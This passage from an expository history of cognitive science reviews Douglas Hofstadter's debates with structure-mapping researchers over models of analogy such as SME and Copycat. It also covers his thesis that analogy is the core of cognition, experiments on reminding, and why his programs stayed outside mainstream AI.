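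Holyoak and Thagard also gave ACME information about which terms have similar meanings, which would count against the numbers. Hofstadter replied that ACME would still accept a concert by the Cleveland Orchestra as a fairly good match for the invasion of Kuwait, because a conductor leads an orchestra much as a president leads a country, and the players march onto a stage. He imagined a defender objecting that Kuwait didn't want to be invaded, whereas the audience was looking forward to the concert. That is true, but someone would have to add this difference to ACME's formulas. The objection changes the question from how the program maps its formulas to which formulas people should give it.

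Hofstadter called the missing ability *gist extraction*, meaning seeing what matters in a situation, and considered it the key to all intelligence. He thought Holyoak and Thagard kept confusing a story with its gist. They wrote that each element of Aesop's fable of the fox and the sour grapes had a counterpart in a story about a rejected job applicant who decides the job would have been boring. But nothing in the job story corresponds to the fox's tail or the vine. The elements match one to one only after someone reduces both stories to a few lines, and Hofstadter admitted that he had missed this on first reading. He accused Holyoak and Thagard of shrinking each situation by hand into "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself", a phrase that Forbus and his co-authors quote.

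Hofstadter did not think one successful analogy was enough to show that someone could see to the heart of things. He expected a person with this ability to show it repeatedly, in different kinds of situations. Holyoak and Thagard had praised George Ball, an American official who opposed the Vietnam War in the 1960s. While his colleagues cited Korea or Munich, Ball compared the American position to that of the French before their defeat in Vietnam in 1954. Hofstadter noted that Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government at the time, so perhaps he had just used the precedent he knew best and been lucky.

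Forbus and his co-authors conceded that the descriptions in some of SME's examples contained little information about their subjects. They replied that Copycat has the same limitation, since it has no information about the shapes of letters and could not detect that b turned upside down resembles p. Hofstadter had left out the shapes on purpose, and Copycat does have to work out the gist of a string such as mrrjjj. But it selects only from concepts its designers picked for letter strings, so it had not shown how to extract the gist of Watergate or Kuwait.

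### How to test a model of thinking

The two sides also disagreed about how to judge a model. Hofstadter thought most cognitive psychologists would test many people, collect statistics and make the program match those statistics, so that it behaved like "Average Ann and Typical Tom". He asked why anyone would want to model "lackluster intellects" when they could try to capture the mind of someone like the physicist Richard Feynman.

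Hofstadter proposed other standards for judging a program. It should often produce the answers that people find obvious, and rarely produce far-fetched ones. Subtle and elegant answers should also be rare, but the program should rate them highly. Its usual route to an answer should seem plausible to a person, and earlier puzzles should influence it as they influence people. He thought a researcher could check all this in casual conversation with "a handful of friends", without large experiments.

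Forbus and his co-authors thought the standards were reasonable but the method of checking them was poor. They wrote that psychologists want to model the processes behind people's answers, and would have a far easier job if matching the statistics were enough. They argued that a researcher who relies on friends has trouble finding out when he is wrong, whereas strangers "who don't care about one's hopes and dreams" regularly produce humbling results. They added that people cannot observe most of what goes on in their own minds. Hofstadter could hardly dispute the last point, because he had argued in 1982 that the important part of thinking is subcognitive and that nobody can report it.

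Experiments can also provide more than averages to imitate, including evidence that conversation with friends would not reveal. In 1989 Forbus and Gentner varied the rules by which SME scores matches, and ruled out some versions because they could not account for human data. A later study by Phillip Wolff and Gentner, which Gentner and Forbus describe, tested the order of the steps in a comparison. "Some salesmen are bulldozers" makes sense, but "Some bulldozers are salesmen" does not. People who had to respond within half a second found the two kinds of sentence equally comprehensible, although they already rejected scrambled nonsense. At 1.6 seconds they strongly preferred the sensible direction. SME's design predicts this result because the program lines up the two sides before it carries any inference from one to the other.

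Hofstadter was right that an average can hide what is interesting. Most people change mrrjjj to mrrkkk, and a model that only reproduced that preference would not explain how anyone arrives at mrrjjjj. Forbus and his co-authors thought the disagreement reflected different goals, because they were looking for mechanisms that all minds share and he wanted to capture an extraordinary thinker at work. They doubted that such a thinker's mechanisms differ much from other people's, and cited studies of Kepler's writings and of working biologists that found many of the same processes as in ordinary students. Hofstadter's students were less dismissive of experiments than he was. Both Mitchell and French compared their programs with people, and Forbus and his co-authors wanted more work of that kind.

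### Understanding an analogy and producing one

Clayton Morrison and Eric Dietrich, then at the State University of New York at Binghamton, argued in 1995 that the dispute rested on a confusion between understanding an analogy and producing one. A student who reads that the atom is like the solar system is given both halves of the comparison and only has to work out how they correspond. Ernest Rutherford, the physicist usually credited with the comparison, had to think of it. On their reading, SME models how people understand analogies and Copycat comes closer to modeling how people produce them, so Hofstadter's group had criticized SME for failing at something it was not designed to do. They partly blamed Gentner for the confusion, because her 1983 paper presents the theory as an account of how people produce analogies and then discusses how people derive meaning from them.

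Morrison and Dietrich called Gentner's view of analogy "horizontal" because she looked for a process common to many subjects, and Hofstadter's "vertical" because he followed a single analogy from raw input up to abstract concepts. SME's designers had not explained where descriptions come from, and Hofstadter's group had not explained how people can make analogies between almost any two subjects. Morrison and Dietrich wanted a theory that would explain both, but did not have one.

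Their distinction answers the complaint that SME fails to discover analogies, but it does not settle the dispute about representation. In the experiment with the prongs, people saw both drawings and only had to say what the two had in common, yet their description of the middle creature still depended on which creature it was paired with. Similarly, a student learning about the atom by analogy with the solar system has to ignore the solar system's heat and light and attend to its arrangement. Understanding an analogy therefore also involves some of the selection that Hofstadter's group considered essential, and a complete model of understanding could not take its descriptions as given.

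The structure-mapping researchers later acknowledged much of this criticism. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) wrote that most models of analogy, including some of their own, relied on small examples and hand-coded representations and did not connect analogy with the rest of thinking. Chalmers and his co-authors had made almost the same complaints twenty-five years earlier. The dispute did not turn researchers against representation itself. In *In Defense of Representation* (2000), Markman, an author of the 1998 reply, and Dietrich, one of those who had tried to reconcile the two sides in 1995, argued that the objections of several cognitive scientists applied only to specific properties of representations.

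The claim that a separate module could never supply usable descriptions has held up less well. Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades SME has worked mostly on descriptions that other programs compute. One of these programs, CogSketch, takes drawings, divides the shapes into edges and records relations such as "above" and "inside". The same descriptions work for several kinds of visual puzzle. With SME comparing the descriptions, the system scored in the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. The puzzles suit such a system because nearly everything on the page belongs to the pattern and a short list of spatial relations describes most of it.

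## The claim that analogy is the core of cognition, 2001–2013

Hofstadter disagreed with the structure-mapping researchers about how people compare two situations, and he also believed that people never stop comparing. In "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", a chapter based on a talk he gave in Sofia, he argued that people make an analogy whenever they recognize or name anything, and that thinking consists of moving from one analogy to the next. The chapter appeared in *The Analogical Mind* (2001), which two of his main opponents, Gentner and Holyoak, edited with Boicho Kokinov. Twelve years later he and the French cognitive scientist Emmanuel Sander expanded the idea into *Surfaces and Essences*, a book of about 600 pages. They wrote it in both French and English, and The Brooklyn Rail's *Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander* (2013) quotes their remark that it "has two originals".

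Hofstadter objected to the phrase "analogical reasoning" mainly because it makes analogy one variety of reasoning, used occasionally to solve a problem. He thought reasoning and problem-solving were themselves far from the centre of human thought, so the phrase made analogy a small part of a small part. He preferred to call it "the very blue that fills the whole sky of cognition". In his view, people spend most of their time on a "nonrandom stroll through long-term memory", in which each thing they notice reminds them of something else, rather than on solving problems. He allowed that this might be "somewhat wrong", and added that many good ideas claim too much at first.

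### A concept as a bundle of analogies

Hofstadter describes a concept as "a tightly packaged bundle of analogies", and the word "shadow" is his main example. English speakers already divide the basic idea in two, since cattle on a hot day look for shade and not for shadow. Many languages have one word for both. From there the concept spreads to cases that have less and less to do with light:

| Phrase | What flows | What blocks it | Where little arrives |
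|---|---|---|---|
| A tree's shadow | Light | The tree | A dark patch of ground |
| Rain shadow | Rain | A mountain range | The Oregon desert east of the Cascades |
| Snow shadow | Falling snow | A tree | A green patch under the branches |
| Population shadow | Births, from one generation to the next | Deaths in a war | The smaller generations that follow |

The phrase "population shadow" extends the idea of a shadow by replacing light with people and space with time, yet someone who has never heard it can still work out what it means. Hofstadter sees no sharp line between such novel uses and conventional ones.

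Hofstadter also believes that everything people call by one name shares some core, but his own examples make that harder to accept. A young swimmer may be in the shadow of her mother, an Olympic swimmer, if the mother gets the attention the daughter might have had. But when a man who has recovered from cancer is "out of the shadow" of his illness, it is difficult to say what the cancer was blocking. Hofstadter partly addresses this problem by comparing a concept to a molecule in which several nuclei share one irregular cloud of electrons.

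The example is convincing about how the word acquired its uses, but it is weaker evidence about what happens in someone's head when they use it. A student who learns "rain shadow" in a geography class can apply it correctly for years without thinking about light.

### Proverbs and chunks

Hofstadter treats longer expressions in the same way. He credits the AI researcher Roger Schank with noticing that people use proverbs as labels for situations. When a colleague who is always late complains that someone else is late, a listener may think of the pot calling the kettle black. The listener has effortlessly matched the pot with the complainer, the kettle with the other person and the blackness with lateness. Hofstadter thinks even "probably" and "ain't" name categories of situation. A general who defends a bombing raid by saying "a Sunday picnic it just ain't" has recognized the kind of situation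 in which bad grammar will work.

Some of Hofstadter's best evidence comes from slips of the tongue. People say "easy-go-lucky" when they have both "easygoing" and "happy-go-lucky" in mind, or promise to "pull no stops unturned". These blends suggest that a situation brings several competing labels to mind at once, but they do not show that analogy is what brings the labels to mind.

A person can apply a proverb to a situation only by perceiving the whole situation as one thing. Hofstadter explains this ability by *chunking*, the lifelong process of combining small concepts into larger ones. An experienced chess player, for example, sees a few groups of pieces, each with a strategic meaning, where a beginner sees separate pieces. Hofstadter suggests that babies are beginners at everything, and that people remember nothing from infancy because their concepts were then too small to contain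 an event. He also has a hunch that the years seem to speed up because chunks grow, so each year contains fewer of them. If a person's *n*th year felt 1/*n* as long as the first, year 70 would pass twice as fast as year 35, though he admits that he included these numbers for entertainment.

Chunking lets the theory cover memories that have no name. Hofstadter once arranged to meet a friend somewhere in the Danish village of Frederikssund. Instead of walking around the streets to find him, the ordinary approach, he waited at the end of a long pier and hoped the friend would spot him. Some fifteen years later he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. After dozens of ordinary attempts he tried words that begin with a silent k, and he remembered the pier just as he realized that this clever idea was failing. In both cases he had chosen the romantic long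 shot and felt his hopes fade. He counts the memory of the pier as a concept, and his group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, draws no distinction between a memory of one event and a concept that covers many.

He combines these ideas in what he calls the central cognitive loop. A person retrieves a chunk from long-term memory, partly unpacks it in short-term memory, and notices a likeness to something else, which prompts the retrieval of another chunk. In a dialogue he based on a real conversation, two people notice what look like warning sirens around the cross on a church. One thinks of the phrase "Praise the Lord and pass the ammunition", and then of a hotel that stored some luggage in its chapel, which a friend joked would protect it. The other thinks of the reverse case, the physicist Niels Bohr, who supposedly hung up a lucky horseshoe, denied believing in it, and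 said he had heard that it worked anyway.

Hofstadter's loop resembles associationism, the old theory that each idea calls up others linked to it. He replied that in his loop a person has to unpack a memory and look at it afresh, so the same memory can lead to different thoughts on different days. Goals enter the loop because people have favourite concepts and keep trying to see the world in terms of them. That seems to explain why someone sees hypocrisy everywhere better than it explains how someone keeps working on a tax return all afternoon.

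### From elevator buttons to Einstein

In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), Hofstadter and Sander applied the theory to everything from pressing a button to discovering relativity. A visitor to an unfamiliar building has never seen its elevator button, but knows from experience with other buttons which finger to use and how hard to press. Hofstadter and Sander define categorization as tentatively linking a new thing to a category already in the mind, and they hold that people make this link by analogy. The book ends with a dialogue whose speakers conclude that categorization and analogy-making are the same process.

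Hofstadter and Sander base part of their case on zeugmas, sentences that use one word in two senses at once. Nobody notices anything odd in "The asparagus tips and the potato dumplings were delicious." The sentence becomes slightly strange if after-dinner witticisms replace the dumplings, and stranger still if the expression of surprise on a friend's face does. Hofstadter and Sander conclude that one mechanism covers the whole range, from plain categorization to bold analogy. They also show that the range depends on the language. English speakers use "play" for both tennis and the violin, Italian speakers need two verbs, and Mandarin speakers use different verbs for four kinds of instrument.

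The examples show that the boundaries are blurred, but they don't establish a single mechanism. A person can speed up smoothly from a stroll to a sprint, for example, even though walking and running are different gaits.

### Is recognition really analogy?

The central argument of both works is short:

```
No new instance of a category exactly matches an earlier one.
So recognizing it takes inexact matching.
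Inexact matching is analogy-making.
So recognizing anything is analogy-making.
```

The opening premise is true, but the next line does not follow from it for every category. A vending machine accepts coins with different scratches because it ignores scratches. Hofstadter and Sander themselves say that what all prime numbers have in common can be stated precisely. A person can find out that 91 is not prime by dividing it by small numbers until 7 goes in 13 times, without comparing it with any prime they have met before. Hofstadter and Sander argue that everyday categories are different. Nobody has a definition that covers every chair, or every shape that readers recognize as a capital A.

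Even the inexact matching involved in recognizing a chair may be simpler than analogy. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) distinguish three kinds of likeness. "Milk is like water" is a literal similarity, because the two share both properties and relations. "Heat is like water" is an analogy, because they share only relations. "The glass tabletop gleamed like water" is a match of mere appearance. On this scheme, recognizing a chair relies mostly on literal similarity. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) similarly call it "simply mundane" when one bicycle reminds someone of another.

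Hofstadter still calls it analogy because, he says, the mind maps something old onto something new that differs from it in countless ways. "How could anyone deny this?" he asks. Gentner and her colleagues deny it, but they add that their three kinds shade into one another, so part of the disagreement is about the word "analogy." The rest is about whether a single process is responsible for all of this. Gentner's article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives him some support on that point, since it reports evidence that the same mapping process operates in both perceptual and conceptual comparisons. But her evidence concerns people who are comparing two things, and someone who recognizes a chair may not be comparing it with anything.

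It is also unclear whether analogy or categorization comes first. In *Unification of Clustering Concept Formation Categorization and Analogy Making*, Foundalis agrees with Hofstadter, his former teacher, that one mechanism underlies both abilities, but he makes categorization the basis of analogy and thinks it appeared earlier in evolution. If analogies create every concept, there must be some account of what the first analogies connected. Treating a single memory as a concept helps, because a baby could compare two memories before having a general category, but the baby would still need some way to register what they have in common. Hofstadter says only that people begin life with a very sparse set of categories.

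### A word that covers everything

In *Beneath the surface*, a review for *Nature*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) objected that the thesis is too broad. He asked whether expecting the future to be like the past, making a Freudian slip or following a convention is an analogy. He wondered whether people can turn any mental process into an analogy "by that very process of analogy".

Hofstadter and Sander come close to demonstrating this themselves. They quote a Japanese stockbroker who said of a collapsing market that one should never catch a falling knife. They then apply his remark to a politician in a scandal, a burning skyscraper and an approaching hurricane, and observe that for a while it seems to fit much of the world. A reader who has spent 500 pages looking for analogies may likewise start to see them everywhere.

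A broad theory can still explain something. Hofstadter and Sander compare reminding to gravity, which seemed too obvious to need explaining until physicists explained it. But Newton's law specified how strongly bodies attract each other, and the motions of the planets could have proved it wrong. The claim that recognition is analogy rules out very little unless someone also explains how the matching works.

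The claim that logic lies at the edge of thought has more content. Hofstadter and Sander defended it by pointing to computers, which reasoned flawlessly and forgot nothing but, in 2013, still translated badly. A search engine could search billions of websites for the phrase "in good faith", but it could not pick out those about the idea. They concluded that machines could not categorize through analogy. Language models can now find pages about good faith, so the example no longer shows a difference between people and machines.

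It also doesn't show that logic is marginal in people. Someone who judges 91 by its resemblance to 89 or 97 will think it is prime until they do the division. Hofstadter can fairly reply that people rarely do such calculations and must first see that one is needed, but even a rarely used calculation can correct a mistake based on resemblance.

### Examples in place of experiments

Reviewers mostly enjoyed the examples in *Surfaces and Essences* but complained about how many there were. Publishers Weekly called the book "distended, unfocused" and its main idea "interesting though not startling". In *Times Higher Education*, Cohen (2013) asked what the notion of a concept explains if words simply stand for concepts, and thought the book's concepts resembled Plato's Forms. His question is harder to answer than his comparison, which is a poor one because Plato's Forms are eternal, while the book's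 concepts differ between languages and change throughout a person's life.

Ball was persuaded that analogy pervades thought, but objected to how much he had to take on trust. *Surfaces and Essences* describes how a child's idea of "Mommy" widens into "mother" and eventually "motherland", but he found no evidence that children develop this way. He admired the chapter that traces Einstein's discoveries to analogies between areas of physics, but noted that it quotes almost nothing by Einstein. Page-A-Day's publisher page for the book quotes a warmer review from *Science*, which called analogy the "indispensable beginning" of understanding, a weaker claim than the book's and easier to defend.

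Hofstadter said in 2001 that he hoped to contribute mainly by changing how people look at familiar things, as Richard Dawkins did in *The Selfish Gene*. He added that his group had already programmed the perceptual part of the loop, at least roughly. He meant Copycat and Tabletop, but neither program had a large memory to search, so nobody had built the part of the loop that would retrieve a memory such as that of a pier in Denmark.

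Ball also thought the thesis offered no way of testing it, which is too harsh. The book's chapter on teaching, for instance, argues that most university students still understand division as sharing, as when 24 candies are split among three children. If so, they should struggle to invent a division word problem whose answer is larger than the number being divided, because no one's share can be larger than the whole. An example of such a problem is how many half-litre bottles ten litres will fill. An experimenter can easily check this prediction, although the result would bear on one analogy and not on the whole theory.

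### What reminds people of what

Psychologists had been testing a more central part of the theory since 1980, when Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. According to a summary by Gentner and colleagues, about 10 per cent of people normally think of it. About 30 per cent did after reading a story about soldiers who converge on a fort, and about 75 per cent did after a hint that the story might help, which suggests that most people could use the analogy but did not think of it unprompted.

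Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus had people read a large set of stories, later gave them new ones, and asked which of the originals came to mind. In one story, a hawk offers her feathers to a hunter, who promises not to shoot at hawks again. A country that sells computers to a warlike neighbour to stay safe does much the same thing. But the new stories mostly reminded people of originals with similar characters and events.

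These results are consistent with Hofstadter's elevator button example, since he counts surface likeness as analogy too. But they cast doubt on his claim that abstract remindings, like the one about the pier, have a "starring role" in thought. If he answered that being reminded of one hawk by another is also an analogy, no experiment on reminding could count against his claim.

Hofstadter and Sander replied that the experiments used unfamiliar plots, whereas in daily life people have ready-made categories, such as "sour grapes" or "pleasant surprise", that bring earlier cases to mind regardless of their setting. Gentner and colleagues had evidence against one version of this reply, in which people simply failed to take in the plots. When given a choice of stories, people could pick the right one by its plot. But they may have stored the plot without a label that a later story would also bring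 to mind.

Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino tried to get closer to ordinary life in a 2015 study, which Gentner describes in an encyclopedia article. They asked people to argue for or against a plan by using an analogy. The plan matched the plot of a popular film that they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the plan also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Gentner concludes that such analogies are rare without surface likeness, though 30 per cent is a fair share of people to think of the film unprompted.

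Sander has since found results more favourable to the book. For *The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events* (2024), Raynal, Clément and Sander showed 129 students six short video clips and then a new one. In one version of the new clip, a guest at a birthday party finds a hair on her slice of cake and gives the slice to someone else so that she can take the last clean one. One earlier clip also showed a birthday cake, and another showed a similar trick in a different setting. The new clip reminded students of the trick more often than of the cake. The same paper reports that Trench and colleagues got mixed results with written stories. People recalled stories with a similar plot more often than similar-looking stories when the latter shared only objects with the new story, but less often when they also shared some relations between the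 objects.

Raynal, Clément and colleagues, again including Sander, asked people for their own memories in *Bridging the “retrieval gap”* (2026). When a prompt described a typical case, such as pretending to like a sweater received as a present, most of the memories matched it in both plot and subject. When the present was less usual, such as a pen for university, more memories shared only the plot than shared only the subject. This supports the idea that familiar categories help people find distant analogies. But the prompts were single sentences that came close to stating the category. A person living through Iran-Contra had to reduce months of news to such a sentence before the affair could remind them of Watergate.

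## Why Hofstadter's work stayed outside mainstream AI, 1980–2013

When *Surfaces and Essences* came out in 2013, Hofstadter had been building models of thinking for about thirty years, and most AI researchers paid them little attention. In *The man who would teach machines to think*, the writer and programmer James Somers reported that colleagues talked about Hofstadter in the past tense. Somers could not find Hofstadter's name in the field's leading textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which is more than 1,000 pages long.

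Hofstadter started from a much better position. Michael Swaine, who sat in on his first course at Indiana, recalls in a magazine column that the computer science department thought hiring him was a coup (Swaine (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*). After *Gödel, Escher, Bach* appeared, people called it the bible of AI. Somers attributes Hofstadter's later place outside the mainstream to the fact that AI changed and he did not. Others blamed the way he behaved as an academic, or thought his programs did too little.

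### From modelling minds to measuring performance

The founders of AI wanted machines that could form concepts and use language, and the US Defense Department paid for much of the early research. In 1969 Congress restricted the department to projects directly related to a military function. By the early 1980s, researchers often built systems with particular buyers in mind. Expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, were the fashionable product. One helped designers choose the piles for a building's foundations, and another summarized maintenance reports on telephone cables.

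Hofstadter had briefly taken the same approach. His first program for predicting number sequences contained many facts about numbers, such as that 27 is a cube. According to Swaine, he later decided that he had fallen into "the expert-systems trap", because the more the program relied on such facts, the less it revealed about general intelligence. He and his students started again with a program that contained fewer facts, whereas a company selling a sequence-solver would have added more.

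By the late 1980s, expert systems were struggling because they failed on cases their rules did not cover. This supported Hofstadter's criticism of rigid rules, but the field turned to statistics rather than to his work. Somers's main example is Candide, a program IBM began in 1988 to translate between English and French. Its developers abandoned writing grammar rules and instead gave the program 2.2 million pairs of matching sentences, mostly from Canadian parliamentary debates.

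A toy version of the method needs only two pairs of phrases, "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". The program starts by treating each of the three French words as an equally likely translation of any English word. For each pair, it then divides the credit for each French word among the English words in the paired phrase, and it recalculates the probabilities from the totals across both pairs.

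```
                       start    round 1    round 2
"the"   → "la"          33%       50%        60%
"house" → "maison"      33%       50%        57%
"house" → "la"          33%       50%        43%
```

"The" appears in both pairs, so its probability is split among three French words, and "house" becomes the more likely source of "maison". After more rounds the program reaches the right translations without any information about what a house is.

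Researchers could score a translation program by comparing its output on unseen sentences with known translations. Russell told Somers that testing on unseen data had been a big step for machine learning in the mid-1980s, but that people had come to see it as the only task. Copycat's puzzles did not suit this kind of test because a puzzle could have more than one reasonable answer, such as mrrkkk and mrrjjjj, and Hofstadter cared more about how the program reached its answer.

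The group's programs for newspaper puzzles show how different modeling human thought was from getting a computer to solve a problem. In four minutes, Somers wrote a program that unscrambles any word by trying every order of its letters until it finds one in a dictionary. A six-letter word has at most 720 orders, which a computer can check almost instantly. Hofstadter spent two years on Jumbo, which had no dictionary, because he wanted to model the way letters seemed to form groups and break up in his own head.

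A later program, Numbo, had to make a target number from five others, for example 114 from 11, 20, 7, 1 and 6. Swaine expects most people to find 20 × 6 − 7 + 1, although (20 − 1) × 6 looks simpler. A program that tries every combination will find both, but it does not help explain why people tend to miss the second. Hofstadter had the same complaint about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He thought it did not show how Kasparov "envisions, understands a chessboard".

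### "An easier problem"

Somers put Hofstadter's case to two people who had succeeded with a different approach. David Ferrucci led the IBM team behind Watson, the computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He said the team had "absolutely not" tried to model human thought. He called Hofstadter's work inspiring, but he wanted to "build computer systems that do something" and did not think theories of cognition were the quickest way to do that. Norvig, by then a director of research at Google, thought Hofstadter had been tackling a really hard problem and said, "I guess I wanted to do an easier problem."

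A writer for The New Atlantis took these answers as a sign that engineers prefer "making over thinking". That seems unfair to Ferrucci, who was also giving his opinion about which approach would work. Hofstadter's group made things too. The remarks are good evidence that aims mattered, since Ferrucci and Norvig both admired Hofstadter and still chose to do something else. They are weaker evidence about the 1980s, because both men were looking back after statistical methods had become dominant. Norvig also conceded only that the problem was hard, not that Copycat was a good start on it.

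Russell and Norvig defend the field's choice in their textbook by noting that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Somers uses the same comparison in Hofstadter's favor. The Wright brothers owed much of their success to testing their ideas cheaply in a six-foot wind tunnel made of scrap metal. He thinks the computer did the same for Hofstadter's group, which could slow down a model of a mental process, change one part and see what happened. But unlike the Wrights, who used their results to build an aircraft, Hofstadter's group never built anything larger from what it had learned about letters and tableware.

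Lack of money explains little of this isolation. The group cost about $100,000 a year to run, and Copycat needed only an ordinary computer, so another laboratory could have taken up the approach without a defence contract. Finding a job for the student who did the work would have been harder than funding it. When AI revived, the openings were in other approaches. Norvig and Sebastian Thrun put their introductory AI course at Stanford online in 2011, and Hayes (2012) reported that 160,000 people signed up. Hayes wondered whether AI would produce "mindlike machines" or show how much a mindless machine could do.

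### His own choices, checked against the record

By Somers's account, Hofstadter had not been to an AI conference in thirty years. Hofstadter said that he and other AI researchers did not communicate, and that he did not enjoy meeting people who were stubborn and did not understand his ideas. His former student Robert French thought this had hurt him. French said that even plate tectonics and evolution needed people to fight for them, and that people who don't defend their ideas lose out to those who promote worse ideas more keenly. Russell said academics cannot "just sit in your bath and have ideas" and expect everyone to get excited, though he conceded that in fifty years people might wish they had listened.

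Hofstadter had withdrawn from AI much more than from the study of analogy. The proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference included his and Mitchell's account of the run on mrrjjj in 1990 and the study of Tabletop in 1992. He gave his talk in Sofia to other researchers on analogy, and two of his main opponents helped edit the book in which it appeared.

Somers also says that Hofstadter did not have to write for journals, because he had tenure and his publisher, Basic Books, would accept anything he sent. He sometimes did anyway. His 1992 paper with Chalmers and French appeared in an AI journal, and a ProQuest list of 94 publications includes a 1997 article about Metacat, written with Marshall, in *Cognitive Studies*. The list also includes a profile of Gödel for *Time*, and its entries for 1983 are mostly *Scientific American* columns, one of them about computer tournaments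 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate.

His books did even less to reach AI researchers. Indiana University's *CRCC/FARG Publications* lists six related to cognitive science, all from Basic Books, and identifies *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* as the one that documents the centre's work. His next book, *Le Ton beau de Marot* (1997), grew out of his attempts to translate a sixteenth-century French poem with three-syllable lines. Hofstadter told Somers, "I don't try to publicize." He still reached far more readers than most scientists do, but few of them were in a position to build on Copycat.

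### How reviewers received the programs

*Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* was his best chance to change this, and reviewers took notice. A reviewer for *The New York Times* suspected that the Indiana group was "on to something momentous". The philosopher Margaret Boden, a leading writer on creativity and computers, reviewed it for *Minds and Machines* (Boden (1997), in *Douglas Hofstadter and the Fluid Analogies Research Group*). In Times Higher Education's *Aesthetic visions beyond logic* (1998), the mathematician Paul Caro said the programs were genuinely creative, while others only imitated creativity. But he wanted the theory to make predictions about the brain, and he doubted that anyone could explain consciousness by starting from small processes and working up.

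Bruce Burns, a psychologist at the University of California at Los Angeles, wrote the most searching review, published in *AI Magazine* in 1995. He suggested that Hofstadter could be considered "the Carl Sagan of AI". Like Sagan, Hofstadter had explained his field to the public and inspired people within it, but some of his colleagues did not take him seriously. Burns thought Hofstadter's basic ideas might be on the right track and wanted to know why they had had so little influence.

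Hofstadter did not think the toy subjects were a good reason for his work to stay outside mainstream AI. He argued that programs that seemed to deal with science or politics also worked in restricted worlds, and that their designers were often vaguer about the restrictions. But a microdomain can also hide assumptions. Burns was unsure how much of the success of the group's programs came from leaving difficult questions to lower-level perception. Copycat, for instance, receives its letters already identified, so it never has to read handwriting.

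Burns was more critical of how Hofstadter argued. Hofstadter had compared several apparently successful AI programs to ELIZA, a 1960s program that seemed to hold a conversation but only returned canned responses. Burns replied that every program probably succeeds partly because of what its designers put into it, so a critic has to examine how much they contributed, including in his own programs.

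His example was the complaint that SME would work just as well with meaningless codes in place of "water" and "ice". Copycat would also work just as well if someone renamed its concept of a successor group SIGMA. The book's answer was that an observer would work out what SIGMA meant by noticing that it became active whenever a successor group was present. Burns asked why an equally astute observer could not decode SME's symbols from the contexts in which they appeared. The cases differ somewhat, because Copycat finds the successor group for itself, while a person tells SME that there is water. But Burns was right that an observer's ability to decode a symbol does not show that it means anything to the program.

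Hofstadter also defended judging AI research largely by intuition, which he thought was 90 per cent of the basis for any project. His index has an entry for the "ambitiousness yet boringness" of Soar, a general model of thinking that Allen Newell developed with two colleagues. Burns accepted that AI models were hard to compare, but he thought the other 10 per cent deserved an argument, because it might become the foundation the field was looking for. He concluded that Hofstadter had made his challenge "too easy to ignore". The structure-mapping researchers made a similar complaint about his methods in 1998.

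Daniel Dennett was the book's most prominent supporter. His *Hofstadter's quest* (Dennett, 1996) gave a sympathetic account of how the programs build abstract thought out of many small mechanical parts. Dennett was also a friend of Hofstadter's and had edited *The Mind's I* with him. In *Instead of a Review* (Dennett, 2007), he said he was too close to Hofstadter and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, to review their latest books properly.

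Dennett described how each discipline he knew found its own reason to dismiss this kind of informed speculation. Neuroscientists objected to the lack of experiments, and philosophers to the lack of definitions and formal arguments. Psychologists wanted models that made testable predictions, and AI researchers wanted a program they could run. Dennett thought such speculation was worthwhile when done by the few people who could do it well. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes the passage in *Dennett's Special Pleading* on Overcoming Bias, asked how much a friend's good opinion should count against rejection by all of those fields.

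Hanson's question is fair, but not all of the objections Dennett lists apply to Hofstadter's work as a whole, because Dennett was describing reactions to books about the mind. Hofstadter's group had several running programs by 1995, and AI researchers had shown little interest in those either.

### Five to nine years for each program

Critics also had a scientific reason for staying away. By Somers's estimate, each of Hofstadter's graduate students took five to nine years to turn a mental process into a working program. Part of the design carried over between programs, and Swaine thought Jumbo and Numbo could almost be called the same program, although one dealt with letters and the other with arithmetic. But the group had to write new concepts and codelets for each subject. Burns suggested that a program might learn its codelets by a process modelled on evolution, in which random variants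 compete and the best survive, but Copycat, Tabletop and Metacat all relied on codelets written by people.

Google Translate, by contrast, improved as its engineers added text. Josh Estelle, an engineer on the team, told Somers that simple methods academics had given up on began to work when the number of examples went from 10,000 to 10 billion. Most of the team did not speak most of the languages the system translated, because they could add a language by collecting more documents. Extending Hofstadter's research to another microdomain required another doctoral student.

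Hofstadter could answer that this is an engineer's standard, and that a small model can still be correct about how people think. That answers the complaint about size well, but not the complaint about learning. His programs started with their concepts already built in, whereas people acquire concepts throughout their lives, and a theory that puts concepts at the centre of thought needs to explain how.

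In 2013 it was still reasonable to expect the statistical approach to stall. Norvig told Somers that Google's systems kept improving with more data, but by less than before. Marshall, who wrote Metacat, said that only "the hard road" would lead all the way. Language models have since taken the statistical approach much further than either man suggested.

### Readers, students and citations

Hofstadter's influence looks greater if it is measured by the people he inspired. Somers credits *Gödel, Escher, Bach* with sending a generation of students into AI. One of them was Ali Minai, who read it as a graduate student in 1988 and, on his blog Barbarikon, calls it a transformative experience. A commenter at The New Atlantis wrote that the book had led him to mathematics, programming and AI, but thought Hofstadter had missed out by working largely alone on a very hard problem.

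Nobody seems to have counted such readers, and those who write about the book tend to be the ones it affected most. They did not necessarily adopt Hofstadter's approach. Minai rejects the idea that statistical AI had abandoned the study of intelligence. He argues that animals also survive by capturing the statistics of their surroundings, so a program that does this may be closer to a brain than its critics admit. Hofstadter himself believed that thoughts emerge statistically from small events, so he disagreed with statistical AI less than it sounds. He objected to systems that learned patterns in text without, as he saw it, forming concepts.

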